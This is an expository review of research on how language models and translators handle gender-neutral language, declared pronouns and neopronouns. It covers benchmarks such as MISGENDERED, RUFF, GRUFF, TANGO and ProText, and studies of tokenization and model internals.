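But translators don't agree on neutral wording either. When three professionals independently rewrote the same sentences for mGeNTE, all three wrote the same version only 9–15% of the time, depending on the language. Two of the three Italian translators gave up on a sentence about a woman who "has a sister", and the third wrote that she was closely related to someone. The English gives the sister's gender, so the translation didn't need to avoid it, but "parent" raises the same difficulty when the gender is unknown.

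Readers may be more tolerant of neutral wording than this suggests. *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* reports a survey in which 98 people compared neutral and gendered Italian translations. They preferred the neutral one in 42.5% of responses, the gendered one in 21%, and found the two equally good in the rest. The researchers suspect that many participants favoured inclusive language on principle. Participants also thought neutral wording suited formal situations best, and the speeches in GeNTE are formal.

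Weber and colleagues found that few studies in this field consult the people affected. Lauscher and colleagues did, surveying 44 people (49 by another count in the same paper), many of them non-binary or transgender. The most popular choice for translating a pronoun was one in the target language that matched the person's identity, but many respondents wanted to avoid pronouns or copy the original one. Native German speakers translated "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy" in four different ways.

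| Method | German translation |
|---|---|
| Repeat the name | Liam hat eine gute Note bekommen, also war Liam glücklich. |
| Leave out the pronoun | Liam erhielt eine gute Note und war deshalb froh. |
| Use "the person" | Liam hat eine gute Note bekommen, deshalb war die Person glücklich. |
| Use a neopronoun | Liam hat eine gute Note bekommen, deswegen freut dey sich. |

Some participants used *they* in English but only a gendered pronoun such as *er* in German, so a translator can't reliably infer someone's pronoun in one language from their pronoun in another. Lauscher and colleagues therefore recommend letting users choose how a translator handles pronouns, and avoiding gendered ones when it can't offer that choice. A setting works well for people translating texts about themselves or their friends, but it helps less with a news article about a stranger, whose pronouns in the target language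 the user may not know. In that case the second German version is probably the safest, because it sounds natural and doesn't indicate Liam's gender.

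## Can a model use the pronouns it has been told a person uses?

When a text states a person's pronouns, as many profiles and email signatures do, a language model only has to pick the right form from those pronouns instead of guessing which ones the person uses. In 2023, most models could not do this with neopronouns. By 2025, the best models nearly always could in short test sentences, but they were much less reliable when continuing a text.

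### The 2023 test

*MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) tested 19 models on short passages that state someone's pronouns and then leave a blank for a pronoun. One begins "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself" and continues, "Aamari was very stoic. ___ rarely showed any emotion." The correct answer is *Xe*.

For a left-to-right model, the researchers wrote 11 versions of the item, filling the gap with *he*, *she*, *they* or one of eight neopronouns. The version to which the model assigned the highest probability counted as its answer. GPT-J, an open-weight model, answered *He*. In similar sentences about Aamari, it answered *her* instead of *xem*, *their* instead of *xyr* and *his* instead of *xyrs*, and was right only with *xemself*.

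The full test combines ten sentences for each of the five pronoun forms with 500 American first names and 11 pronoun sets, for a total of 275,000 combinations. With 14 ways of stating the pronouns, that comes to about 3.8 million items.

On average, the models were right 75.9% of the time with *he* and *she*, 34.2% with *they* and 7.7% with neopronouns. Picking at random from 11 options would give 9.1%, so the models did slightly worse than chance on neopronouns. They favoured familiar pronouns even though the text they were given contained the answer.

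Scores for *they* varied widely between models. OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B, both from Meta, scored 94.2% and 92.5%, while the smallest OPT model scored 21.2%. So some fairly small models could already handle *they* in 2023. The same two models scored only 11.9% and 16.5% on neopronouns.

Accuracy with neopronouns rose from 4.8% when the item gave only two forms, such as *xe/xem*, to 9.4% when it gave four or five. This makes sense, because a reader who has never seen *xe* can't work out from *xe/xem* that the possessive is *xyr*.

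Putting solved examples in the prompt helped much more. With 20 examples, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on neopronouns rose from 16.5% to 64.7%. But its accuracy on *they* fell from 92.5% to 80.7%, and was only 61.4% with four examples. Accuracy on *they* may have fallen because the examples never used the pronoun being tested, so an item about *they* followed examples with other pronouns, most of them neopronouns.

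### Two sets of figures

*Do They Understand Them?*, which updated the test in 2025, gives the 2023 scores as 31.0% for *they* and 7.6% for neopronouns. Those figures are also genuine and come from the version that Hossain and colleagues published in the conference proceedings, which covers 18 models. A revision of *MISGENDERED* posted in July 2023 added LLaMA-7B. If that model got *they* right about 92% of the time, it would be enough to raise the average from 31.0% to about 34.2%: (18 × 31.0 + 92) ÷ 19 ≈ 34.2.

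The 2025 paper combines these two scores with the revision's 75.9% for *he* and *she*. It also reports that the earlier study tested ChatGPT and found about 75% accuracy on neopronouns, but neither version of that study included ChatGPT. Neopronoun handling has clearly improved since 2023, but the earlier study doesn't support the 2025 paper's claim of a rise from 75% to over 95%.

### Five models from 2024 and 2025

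The updated test, MISGENDERED+, uses the same kind of item. The table shows the percentage of gaps each model filled correctly, first without examples in the prompt and then with them. The last column shows the average score across the eight neopronouns.

| Model | he | she | they | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 → 93.3 | 95.2 → 95.9 | 98.2 → 99.4 | 96.8 → 97.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 89.0 | 99.1 → 96.3 | 97.8 → 99.7 |
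| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 → 77.9 | 15.7 → 83.6 | 24.0 → 99.7 | 30.7 → 89.1 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 → 76.3 | 88.8 → 80.6 | 64.4 → 79.4 | 61.8 → 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 → 80.3 | 86.4 → 85.1 | 94.2 → 98.4 | 73.9 → 94.3 |

When given no examples, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 90% on all 11 pronoun sets. Claude was right every time with *xe* but only 90.2% of the time with *he*, the reverse of the pattern in 2023. One possible reason is that a name like Abigail may make a model less likely to use *he*, even when that is the stated pronoun, whereas nothing comparable makes it less likely to use a stated *xe*.

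DeepSeek-V3 writes fluent English, so its 21.0% on *he* is strange. Trouble with the task's format seems a more likely cause than too little English in its training, which is what *Do They Understand Them?* suggests. A few examples raised its score on *they* from 24.0% to 99.7%, far too large a gain for a model that hadn't already learned the word. It also averaged 95.1% on another task in the same study that only required replying with a letter.

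Without examples, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.0% on *thon* and 1.2% on *vi*. Format should affect every pronoun about equally, so it can't be the whole explanation. *Thon* may be easier because its subject and object forms are identical, which leaves fewer wrong forms to choose.

The weaker models also had trouble with certain pronoun forms. Without examples, Qwen-Turbo was right 91.2% of the time with subject forms like *xe*, but only 34.2% with possessives that stand alone, like *xyrs*.

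Other open-weight models have improved too. In *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues scored models by probability, as in 2023, and found that Mixtral-8x22B got every *xe* item right. Its task was easier because it had only four pronouns to choose from.

These scores may somewhat overstate models' ability, since a sentence that lists someone's pronouns makes the purpose of the test fairly obvious. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models choose *they* more often, and *he* less often, when a prompt resembles a test for gender bias.

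### When the name and the pronoun don't match

In a 2023 study by Hossain and colleagues, a person's name had a large effect on whether models used the stated pronoun correctly. When the pronoun was *he*, the models were right 92.1% of the time for men's names and 34.7% for women's. When it was *she*, they were right 91.4% of the time for women's names and 44.2% for men's. They did best on neopronouns with unisex names. The ten names with the best results included Britain, Vegas and Shell, which are better known as places or a company. The models had presumably seen few sentences that used *he* or *she* for these names.

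The second task in *Do They Understand Them?* tests the same conflict in newer models. It asks whether a named person, such as an Alex who uses *xe*, is male, female or non-binary. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the pronoun when the name suggested a different gender.

| Model | *he*, woman's name | *she*, man's name | Neopronoun, man's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
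| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.7 | 91.5 | 98.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 70.1 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 75.7 | 63.1 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.8 | 81.9 | 77.6 |

Claude's 41.7% suggests that it often gave more weight to a woman's name than to *he*. But the accuracy figure counts "female" and "non-binary" as equally wrong, though "non-binary" would be a reasonable guess about someone called Abigail who uses *he*. All five models scored at least 97.7% when a neopronoun followed a woman's name, so men's names were harder for some of them.

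The scoring also gives models credit for inferring gender from pronouns, which Hossain and colleagues warned against in the original paper. Because the prompt asks for the most likely identity, "non-binary" is a sensible guess for *xe*, but training a model to score well on this task would teach it to make that guess about everyone who uses *xe*. The task is more useful for checking whether a model relies on the pronoun or the name.

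### Continuing a text

Filling a gap with the right pronoun is easier for a model than continuing to use it. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) asked 22 models to continue unfinished sentences. The test had 200 sentence beginnings, each in 11 versions, one for each pronoun set. One beginning, about a school janitor who is a writer, includes the words "aer gained some fame for aer debut novel, and". Vicuna, a small model, continued correctly with "I really enjoy aer writing style".

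Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average of 75% of the pronouns in its continuations coming from the right set, followed by GPT-4o with 73%. Large models usually scored above 90% with *he* and *she*, but even the best rarely passed 50% on neopronouns such as *ae*, *co*, *ze* and *thon*. That is far below their scores on MISGENDERED+. Two differences between the tasks probably matter. Shan and colleagues used the pronoun in the text but did not list its forms, and a model that continues a text can choose any words.

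A model can score low on this test without misgendering anyone. When the text said that an auditor would read a book "by emself", GPT-4o wrote that the auditor would "provide feedback independently", which avoids the pronoun. Shan and colleagues counted this as an omission. Almost half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's continuations had no pronoun, which lowered its score.

Replacing the pronoun is worse. Many models turned *xe* and *ze* into *she*, and *ae*, *co* and *thon* into *he*. Claude Sonnet 4 also changed ordinary pronouns to fit a name. After a text about Sophia, an author best known for "his book", it wrote "her book". The text didn't say that *his* was deliberate, so someone who had mistyped it might welcome the change. The change would be much harder to defend if the text had said "Sophia's pronouns are he/him".

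Few results have been published for 2026 models, and no study seems to have tested the newest ones on declared English neopronouns. Hartmann tested several of them, but only on understanding *they*. *ProText* (2026) uses longer texts but leaves out neopronouns. It reports misgendering in under 5% of cases when the text used *he* or *she*, but models often added a gendered pronoun when the text used *they* or no pronoun. Today's leading models can probably fill the gap in the Aamari example easily, but it is less clear how well they keep using *xe* over several pages.

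### How rare the pronouns are

Hossain and colleagues partly attribute the poor results of 2023 to a shortage of examples in the training data. In C4, a collection of web pages used to train the T5 models, about 553 million documents contain a form of *he*, and 2.5 million contain a form of *xe*. In the Pile, the collection used to train GPT-J, forms of *he* appear in about 1,200 times as many documents as forms of *xe*.

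Even these counts overstate how often people use neopronouns, because many of the matches aren't pronouns. Forms of *co* appear in 172 million C4 documents, but one of the top results was an advertisement for a sign company in "Agate, CO", where CO means Colorado. A model can't learn to use a pronoun from matches like this, which may be why the models were right only 2.1% of the time with *co* but 18.1% with *thon*, even though *thon* appears in far fewer documents.

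*They* has the opposite problem. It appears in more C4 documents than *he*, but mostly as a plural.

### How a rare pronoun ends up in pieces

A word's rarity also affects how a model processes it. In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) studied byte-pair encoding, the method many language models use to divide text into tokens. Before training a model, developers build its list of tokens from a large body of text. They start with single characters, then add the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens to the list as a new token. For example, *h* and *e* might become *he*, and later *he* and *r* might become *her*. Developers repeat this step until the list is full, at about 50,000 tokens for the models in this study.

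Tokenizers represent common words as single tokens but leave rare ones in several pieces. *Her* is one token, while *xem* is *x* + *em* and *xirself* is *x* + *ir* + *self*. (Ovalle and colleagues use the spelling *xir*, not *xyr*.) The five forms of *he* take six tokens in total, an average of 1.2 per word, while the five forms of *xe* take ten, an average of 2.

Splitting *xir* into *x* and *ir* causes trouble because the model learns a single vector for each token from every place the token appears. *Ir* also occurs in unrelated words, so its vector mixes information from all of them. The model then has to learn from very few examples that *x* followed by *ir* behaves like *her*.

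To find out whether models had learned this, Ovalle and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They used an extended version of the 2023 test and measured three things:

- how often the model chose the declared pronoun
- how often it chose the wrong form of the pronoun, such as "Hers went to the store"
- how often it preferred an ungrammatical sentence with an extra word before the pronoun, such as "the fan asked the xem for an autograph"

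All four models chose *xe* correctly less than 1% of the time. They used the wrong form of it in 76% to 80% of cases, compared with 3% to 8% for *he*, and preferred the extra word in 85% to 95%, apparently treating *xem* as a noun. Pronouns with more grammatical errors also tended to have more misgendering, but this correlation doesn't show that splitting words causes either problem, because the pronouns' rarity alone could produce both.

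### Giving *xe* its own tokens

A better test is to train the same model on the same text, with and without splitting the pronoun into several tokens. Ovalle and colleagues took 462,345 Wikipedia biographies and replaced between 10% and 50% of the uses of *he* and *she* with *xe*. They then trained Pythia further on the result, either with its original tokens or with a new, unsplit token for each form of *xe*.

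They also compared training the whole model with training only its word vectors. The second method was based on the theory that the model could already place English pronouns correctly and only had to learn that *xe* was one. The table shows results, in percentages, for the smallest model (70 million parameters) when 10% of the pronouns were *xe*.

| Tokens | What the training changed | *he* correct | *she* correct | *xe* correct | Extra word before *xe* |
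|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 96.8 | 71.6 | 0.7 | 85.0 |
| Original | Whole model | 89.6 | 86.1 | 14.5 | 89.5 |
| New | Whole model | 94.8 | 83.5 | 37.8 | 27.0 |
| Original | Word vectors | 86.5 | 72.9 | 16.8 | 65.4 |
| New | Word vectors | 85.0 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 34.8 |

The new tokens more than doubled accuracy on *xe* with either kind of training, and the model became much less likely to put "the" in front of it. This is good evidence that splitting harms a small model's performance. With the original tokens and whole-model training, accuracy on *xe* was about 14% whether *xe* made up 10% or 50% of the pronouns, so more text did not make up for the splitting.

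The study's best-known result, a rise in accuracy from 14.1% to 58.4%, comes from the texts in which half the pronouns were *xe*. That comparison changes both the tokens, from the original to the new ones, and the training, from the whole model to only the word vectors. Changing only the tokens raised accuracy from 14.1% to 26.7% with whole-model training and from 18.5% to 58.4% with word-vector training.

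The version that reached 58.4% was less accurate than the untrained model on *he*, falling from 96.8% to 77.5%, and on *she*, falling from 71.6% to 58.2%. Ovalle and colleagues consider some loss acceptable because it helps the group that the model served worst, but they leave the choice to the people affected. A developer could reasonably prefer the version in the third row of the table, which gains less on *xe* but loses only two points on *he* and improves on *she*.

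The remedy helped less with grammar than the extra-word result suggests. When 10% of the pronouns were *xe*, the two versions of the smallest model with new tokens still chose the wrong form of *xe* in 57% and 60% of cases, about the same as after ordinary training. They had learned that *xem* was a pronoun, but often not when to use it instead of *xir*.

Larger versions of Pythia also improved, but not in proportion to their size. With new tokens and whole-model training, a model with 410 million parameters reached 56.2%, while one with 1.4 billion reached 45.0%.

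Splitting can't explain all the misgendering, because *xe* is a single token in Pythia, and one of the untrained models scored 0.00% across all five forms, including that one. Tokenisers also still break up uncommon text. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that the tokeniser of Qwen3, a recent open-weight model, uses about ten times as many tokens for Odia, an Indian language, as for the same text in English. The high scores of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are therefore probably due more to their size and training than to better tokenisation. New tokens are likely to matter most for small models, which have less capacity to learn pronouns that are split into pieces.

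## Why do models lose a person's pronoun when someone else is mentioned?

Tests of declared pronouns usually mention only one person, so a model can often pass by repeating the pronoun it has just seen. Most real texts mention several people. If a report introduces an accountant as *her* and then mentions a taxpayer whose pronoun is *their*, the model has to use *her* again when the report returns to the accountant. Reusing the pronoun already given for a person, even after the text mentions someone else, is called pronoun fidelity. Many language models manage it only when the text mentions nobody else.

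### The accountant and the taxpayer

*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "pronoun fidelity" and a test for it called RUFF. One text in the test begins, "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full," and ends with a gap to fill, "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns." Only the accountant can have such charges, so the answer is *her*. Harder versions put one to five distractors between these sentences, which are sentences about another person with a different pronoun, such as "The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early."

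The researchers paired each of 60 occupations with a second person, such as a janitor with a child. For each occupation, they wrote three sentences with a gap for a pronoun, one each for the subject, object and possessive forms. They combined these 180 sentences with ten openings on topics such as hunger and sleep, and with *he*, *she*, *they* and *xe*, to make 7,200 texts without distractors. Adding distractors brings the total to more than 5 million, from which the researchers drew samples. Two people filled the gaps in 600 texts, and each got 99.8% right.

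Gautam and colleagues tested 37 versions of models released up to 2023, the largest with 70 billion parameters. For most versions, they took the most probable of the four pronouns as the model's answer, as in the 2023 test. Random guessing would score 25%. The most probable pronoun can differ from the one a model writes. Subramonian and colleagues found that evaluating probabilities and evaluating generated text gave conflicting results on 20.2% of items across three tests, including RUFF.

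With no distractor, every model beat random guessing, and the best, a small masked model called MosaicBERT, scored 95%. The models did best with *he*, then *she*, and worst with *they* and *xe*. The smallest left-to-right models almost never chose *xe*, but those with at least 6.7 billion parameters did better with *xe* than with *they*. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters got *xe* right 96% of the time. This task is easier than most tests of neopronouns because the exact form the model needs has just appeared in the text.

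A single distractor lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Left-to-right models got steadily worse as more were added. With five, the largest Llama 2 was right 37% of the time. Masked models did worst with one distractor and partly recovered as more were added. MosaicBERT was right 87% of the time with five, although the largest Llama 2 has about 500 times as many parameters.

Gautam and colleagues suggest that masked models can connect the two mentions of the accountant more easily because they use the words on both sides of the gap. They also suggest that learning to predict the next word makes left-to-right models favour recent words. They didn't test either explanation, and the method for calculating a text's probability also differs between the two kinds of model. The weakness matters more in left-to-right models because today's chatbots are left-to-right.

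### Tracking or copying?

A program that always copied the most recent pronoun would score 100% on RUFF without distractors and 0% with them. So a good score on texts about one person is poor evidence that a model keeps track of who uses which pronoun.

High scores with distractors would not prove that a model tracks which pronoun belongs to whom, because RUFF always introduces the right person first. A program that always copied the first pronoun would get every item right, so low scores on RUFF are more informative than high ones. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that copying would work and warn developers not to train models on the data. Putting the taxpayer first in half the texts would make the test much harder to pass by copying.

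The wrong answers hint at what the models are doing. In the accountant example, a model that misses *her* might repeat the taxpayer's pronoun, *their*. It might instead choose *his*, if that is its default for accountants, meaning the pronoun it prefers when the text gives none. Or it might choose *xyr*, which neither repetition nor a default of *his* would explain. Gautam and colleagues set aside cases in which the other person's pronoun was also the model's default. Of the remaining errors, 74% to 93% were either the other person's pronoun or the default.

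In most models, the more common error was repeating the other person's pronoun. In left-to-right models, the share of errors from repetition grew as distractors were added, levelling off just below 85%. The larger version of BERT was an exception, and it mostly fell back on its default pronoun when there were two or more distractors.

### German repeats the gender

German should make the task easier because the article and noun usually show gender too. *Die Tierärztin* ("the vet") is feminine every time it appears. Mewes and colleagues built GRUFF, a German version of RUFF, with the pronouns *er* (he), *sie* (she), *xier* and *en*. They paired the two neopronouns with gender-neutral nouns such as *dier Tierarzt\*in* and *de Tierarzte*.

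The study tested four masked models and three compressed left-to-right models: Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and two versions of SauerkrautLM, a model adapted to German. It did not include reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, or commercial chatbots.

Without an introductory sentence, the models chose *er* after masculine nouns and *sie* after feminine ones almost every time. After neutral nouns they almost never chose *xier* or *en*, even though Mewes and colleagues accepted either. When an introductory sentence used one of these neopronouns, the models could generally reuse it.

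Distractors then lowered accuracy sharply for all four pronouns, while three people who filled in a sample of the texts made no mistakes. Across texts with zero to five distractors, the models were right on average 66.5% of the time with *er*, 63.2% with *sie*, 66.7% with *xier* and 23.5% with *en*. Pairing *en* with the other kind of neutral noun didn't raise its score. The researchers suspect that *en* is hard because the same letters appear in so many German words, including most infinitives, which end in *-en*.

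Forgetting can't fully explain the German errors, even if it could explain why models lose the accountant's pronoun in English. One GRUFF text ends *Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet* ("The vet said that ___ does not work at weekends"). The feminine noun is in the same sentence as the blank, and the models hardly ever got such sentences wrong without a distractor. But they made mistakes after a sentence about a pet owner with a different pronoun. With one distractor, 81% to 86% of the masked models' errors repeated the distractor's pronoun, as did 57% to 75% of the left-to-right models' errors. The distractor seems to compete with information that the model still has.

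Mewes and colleagues conclude that German's gender marking makes pronoun fidelity higher and more robust than in English. That may be true, but they didn't run the same models in both languages. The results for masculine and feminine pronouns are firmer evidence that the languages differ. The gap between *er* and *sie* was not statistically significant, whereas the English models did clearly better with *he* than with *she*.

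### Three sources for one pronoun

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for this competition inside ten left-to-right models. They first measured how often the models chose the correct pronoun from *he*, *she* and *they* in English texts from RUFF. The table shows the percentages for seven of the models.

| Model | No distractor | One distractor | *he*, one distractor | *she*, one distractor | *they*, one distractor |
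|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 51.2 | 33.3 | 24.4 | 97.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.4 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 33.3 | 62.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.6 | 46.0 | 98.8 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 85.4 | 51.6 | 41.7 | 45.8 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.6 | 80.4 | 88.7 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.4 | 43.2 | 90.5 | 34.5 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.2 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 84.5 | 83.5 |

Across all ten models, one distractor lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average, from 79% to 58%. That is less than the 34-point drop in 2024, but the options and the way of asking also differed. The models varied in which pronouns they handled well. The smaller Llama was almost perfect with *they* but did badly with *he* and *she*, while OLMo 2 7B did well with *he* and badly with *they*.

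Trinley and colleagues explain their account with a text about a technician introduced as *they*. A customer who "had slept deeply" is then introduced as *she*, and the text ends, "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair." They consider three mechanisms that could supply the missing pronoun:

- Binding: the model has linked *technician* to *they* and retrieves the pair, so it predicts *they*.
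- Recency: the model repeats the latest pronoun, so it predicts *she*.
- Stereotype: the model uses the pronoun it associates with technicians, so it predicts *he*.

Only binding gives the right answer. "Stereotype" here means the pronoun the model prefers for an occupation when the text gives none, which isn't always a stereotype in the ordinary sense. For example, OLMo 2 1B preferred *he* for all 60 occupations, including nurse.

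### Swapping part of the model's state

Trinley and colleagues tested whether a model contains these mechanisms using a technique called an interchange intervention. A model turns the words of a text into long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers run the model on two texts, copy some of the numbers from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as their theory predicts.

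The test for binding changes the customer's pronoun to *he*. In the main text, binding predicts *they* for the technician, while recency and stereotype both predict *he*. A second text introduces the technician as *she*. If the numbers copied from it carry the link between the technician and a pronoun, the answer to the main text should become *she*. Neither the customer's pronoun nor the stereotype could produce that answer, so it would have to come from the second text.

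The researchers don't know in advance which numbers to copy, and a single number rarely represents a single idea, so they train a search procedure to find the combination that best produces the predicted change. They ran the full search on six models, where copying the combination for binding produced the predicted answer in 52% to 93% of cases. They also found combinations for recency and stereotype in all six, and no mechanism was strongest in every model.

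They then tried each combination on texts for testing the other mechanisms. On the recency texts, the recency combination in Qwen2.5 7B succeeded in 90% of cases, compared with 32% for binding and 39% for stereotype. On the stereotype texts, however, the binding combination did better (94%) than the stereotype one (81%).

Binding and stereotype therefore overlap inside the model, while recency is more separate. The overlap makes sense because both connect a pronoun to an occupation, binding through the text and stereotype through training. Deleting the part of the model that holds the stereotype might therefore also damage its ability to link this technician to *they*.

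Attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one, show a similar division. In OLMo 2 7B, switching off 11 heads that seemed to retrieve the occupation together with its pronoun cut accuracy from 80% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads had no effect. Copying the latest pronoun usually involved many heads, each with a small effect. But in Qwen2.5 7B, switching off one head identified with copying raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. Trinley and colleagues take this as a sign that the two routes compete. These tests used only 50 texts each, and Llama 3.1 8B did not show the same pattern.

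### How much does the mixture explain?

Trinley and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a simple formula that predicts a model's probabilities for *he*, *she* and *they*. Each mechanism adds a weight to the score of the pronoun it predicts, and the scores become probabilities:

P(pronoun) = e^(its score) / (e^(score of *he*) + e^(score of *she*) + e^(score of *they*))

Suppose, with invented weights, that binding adds 1 to *they*, recency adds 2 to *she* and stereotype adds 1 to *he*. The model would choose *she* with 58% probability, and *they* and *he* with 21% each. If the customer's pronoun were *he* instead, recency and stereotype would both add to *he*, giving it a score of 3 and a probability of 84%, and *they* would fall to 11%.

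The paper reports that this mixture accounts for 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour. This figure measures how similar the mixture's predicted probabilities are to the model's actual ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than the share of answers it predicts correctly. The measure is lenient. If a model gave *he* 60%, *she* 30% and *they* 10%, and the mixture predicted 30%, 60% and 10%, the similarity would still be about 0.93, even though the two favour different pronouns.

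Simpler formulas scored nearly as well. Stereotype alone scored 0.87 to 0.99, depending on the model. Leaving binding out of the full mixture changed the score by less than 0.03 and sometimes improved it. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype and that binding contributes little.

The accuracy figures make that conclusion doubtful for at least some models. With one distractor, Gemma 2 9B was right 81.1% of the time when the correct answer was *they*. The distractor's pronoun was never *they* in those texts, and the model's default was always *he* or *she*, so neither repeating the distractor's pronoun nor falling back on the default could produce the right answer. The formula may hide the role of binding because, with only three pronouns, lowering the scores of *he* and *she* has the same effect as raising the score of *they*.

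The interventions are stronger evidence than the mixture because they change a model's answers instead of fitting a curve to them. The researchers accept, though, that another mechanism might explain the behaviour equally well. They left out *xe* because the method only works with single-token pronouns, and models usually split *xe* into several tokens. It is unknown whether models handle neopronouns in the same way.

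### Does training in reasoning help?

A reasoning model could in principle avoid the problem by first writing down that the technician uses *they* and the customer uses *she*. But when Gautam and colleagues asked an ordinary model, the largest FLAN-T5, to think step by step in 2024, its accuracy fell.

*Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six models with versions that DeepSeek had trained further on about 800,000 examples generated by its reasoning model R1. Three-quarters of the examples were about mathematics, code or logic. Gautam ran all 12 models on six tests, three of coreference and three of pronoun fidelity, including RUFF with and without a distractor.

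The paper's title reports an improvement, yet Mewes and colleagues cite it as evidence that reasoning models barely beat chance when a text involves more than one person. Both descriptions are fair. Accuracy rose on all six tests, by 31% on average relative to where it started. A rise of that size would take a model from 40% to about 52%, for example. On the tests with two candidates, most of the models ended up only slightly above what they would get by picking one of the two at random. The title is about the change, and the citation is about the level after it. (Chance is 50% when there are two candidates, which is a higher bar than the 25% used for RUFF in 2024.)

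It is less clear that learning mathematics and code caused the improvement. Five of the six original models had no training in following instructions, so they sometimes gave incomplete answers or filled the gap with a word like "the". DeepSeek's training taught them to answer properly as well as to reason. Llama 3.3 70B, the only original model that could already follow instructions, improved less on coreference and got worse on both tests of pronoun fidelity without a distractor.

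Gautam also compared four of the models with versions that had instead been trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek's training helped more with coreference, while ordinary instruction training helped more with pronoun fidelity. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that training in formal reasoning helps a model work out whom a pronoun refers to, but weak evidence that it helps the model keep using the right pronoun.

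Gautam read the written reasoning behind 116 answers that had become correct after DeepSeek's training and judged 78% of it plausible. One model worked out the object form of *ae* by comparing it with *him* and *them*. Other reasoning was nonsense, even when the answer was right. Given a text about Keith, whose pronouns are *co/co/cos/coself*, a model guessed that *co* meant a couple of people and repeatedly called Keith "he" before correctly answering *co*. Users who can read the reasoning would see this misgendering, but a test that marks only the final answer would miss it.

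The reasoning models in this study are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published RUFF or GRUFF results for those newer models. They may well do much better. RUFF has been public since 2024 and its texts may be in their training data, so a fair test would need new texts.

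## How do models gender people in free writing, and do the tests catch it?

People mostly use chatbots to write, rewrite or summarise whole texts, where the model can choose any wording. It can misgender someone by changing a pronoun given in the text, or assign a gender by adding *he* or *she* where the text doesn't specify the person's gender. Free writing is harder to score than a fill-in-the-blank test, because somebody has to work out whom each pronoun refers to.

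### TANGO and the first pronoun

*I'm fully who I am* (Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues, 2023) introduced TANGO, an early test of free writing. In the half about misgendering, a model continues 2,880 opening sentences adapted from the Nonbinary Wiki, a community-written reference site. Each sentence introduces a person and uses their pronoun. For example, one describes an author called Casey who is known for "their book". The sentences are divided equally among *he*, *she*, *they*, *xe*, *ey* and *fae*. Three-quarters name the person, and the rest use a description such as "the cellist in my orchestra".

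Scoring a continuation requires finding the pronouns that refer to Casey. Ovalle and colleagues tried coreference programs, but these often missed neopronouns, so they checked only the first pronoun the model wrote. If it wasn't one of Casey's pronouns, they counted the continuation as misgendering Casey.

They also paid human raters to check 1,200 continuations from three older models. The table shows the percentage of continuations in which the raters found the right pronoun.

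| Model | *he* or *she* | *they* | *xe*, *ey* or *fae* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.8 | 46.0 | 10.1 |
| GPT-Neo | 83.9 | 36.5 | 16.6 |
| OPT | 93.7 | 46.7 | 60.8 |

OPT's 60.8% is misleading because the model often just repeated the opening sentence, pronoun included. In a separate test, ChatGPT did much better, with 96% for *he* and *she*, 95% for *they* and 74% for neopronouns.

When the older models made mistakes, they tended to use *he*, which was the most common pronoun even after sentences with *xe*. The models also handled *they* better after a description than after a name. The share of correct continuations rose from 22% to 67% in one model, but only from 33% to 35% in another. Human readers also find *they* easier when it doesn't refer to a particular person. When the models used *fae* as a subject, they put "the" or "a" in front of it 43% of the time, perhaps because *fae*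 is also a noun for fairies.

The first-pronoun rule agreed with the raters on 85% of GPT-2's continuations, 89% of GPT-Neo's and 95% of OPT's. The raters were also an imperfect standard. In a screening exercise, they got 45% of the neopronoun questions wrong before a short lesson and 17% wrong after it.

### Rewriting someone else's text

*ProText*, from researchers at Apple, tests what happens to gender when a model rewrites a text. 100 native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States wrote 640 messages, emails and notes, averaging 66 words. Each text is about one main person, identified by name, job, title or a family word such as "husband". It refers to that person as *he*, *she* or *they*, or uses no pronoun. In April 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite every text twice, once as journalism and once to make it funnier.

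Under the test's rules, a model may keep the gender of the original, leave out pronouns or use neutral ones. It may not add a gendered pronoun that the original lacks, or change a gendered word to a different gender.

When the original used *he* or *she*, the models broke these rules less than 5% of the time. When it used *they* or no pronoun, the models often added *he* or *she* according to stereotypes, so nurses became *she* and doctors became *he*. People described neutrally, for example as a "healthcare worker", became *he* more often than *she*. One text mentioned a social worker without a pronoun, and Gemini's version called this person "the nice lady".

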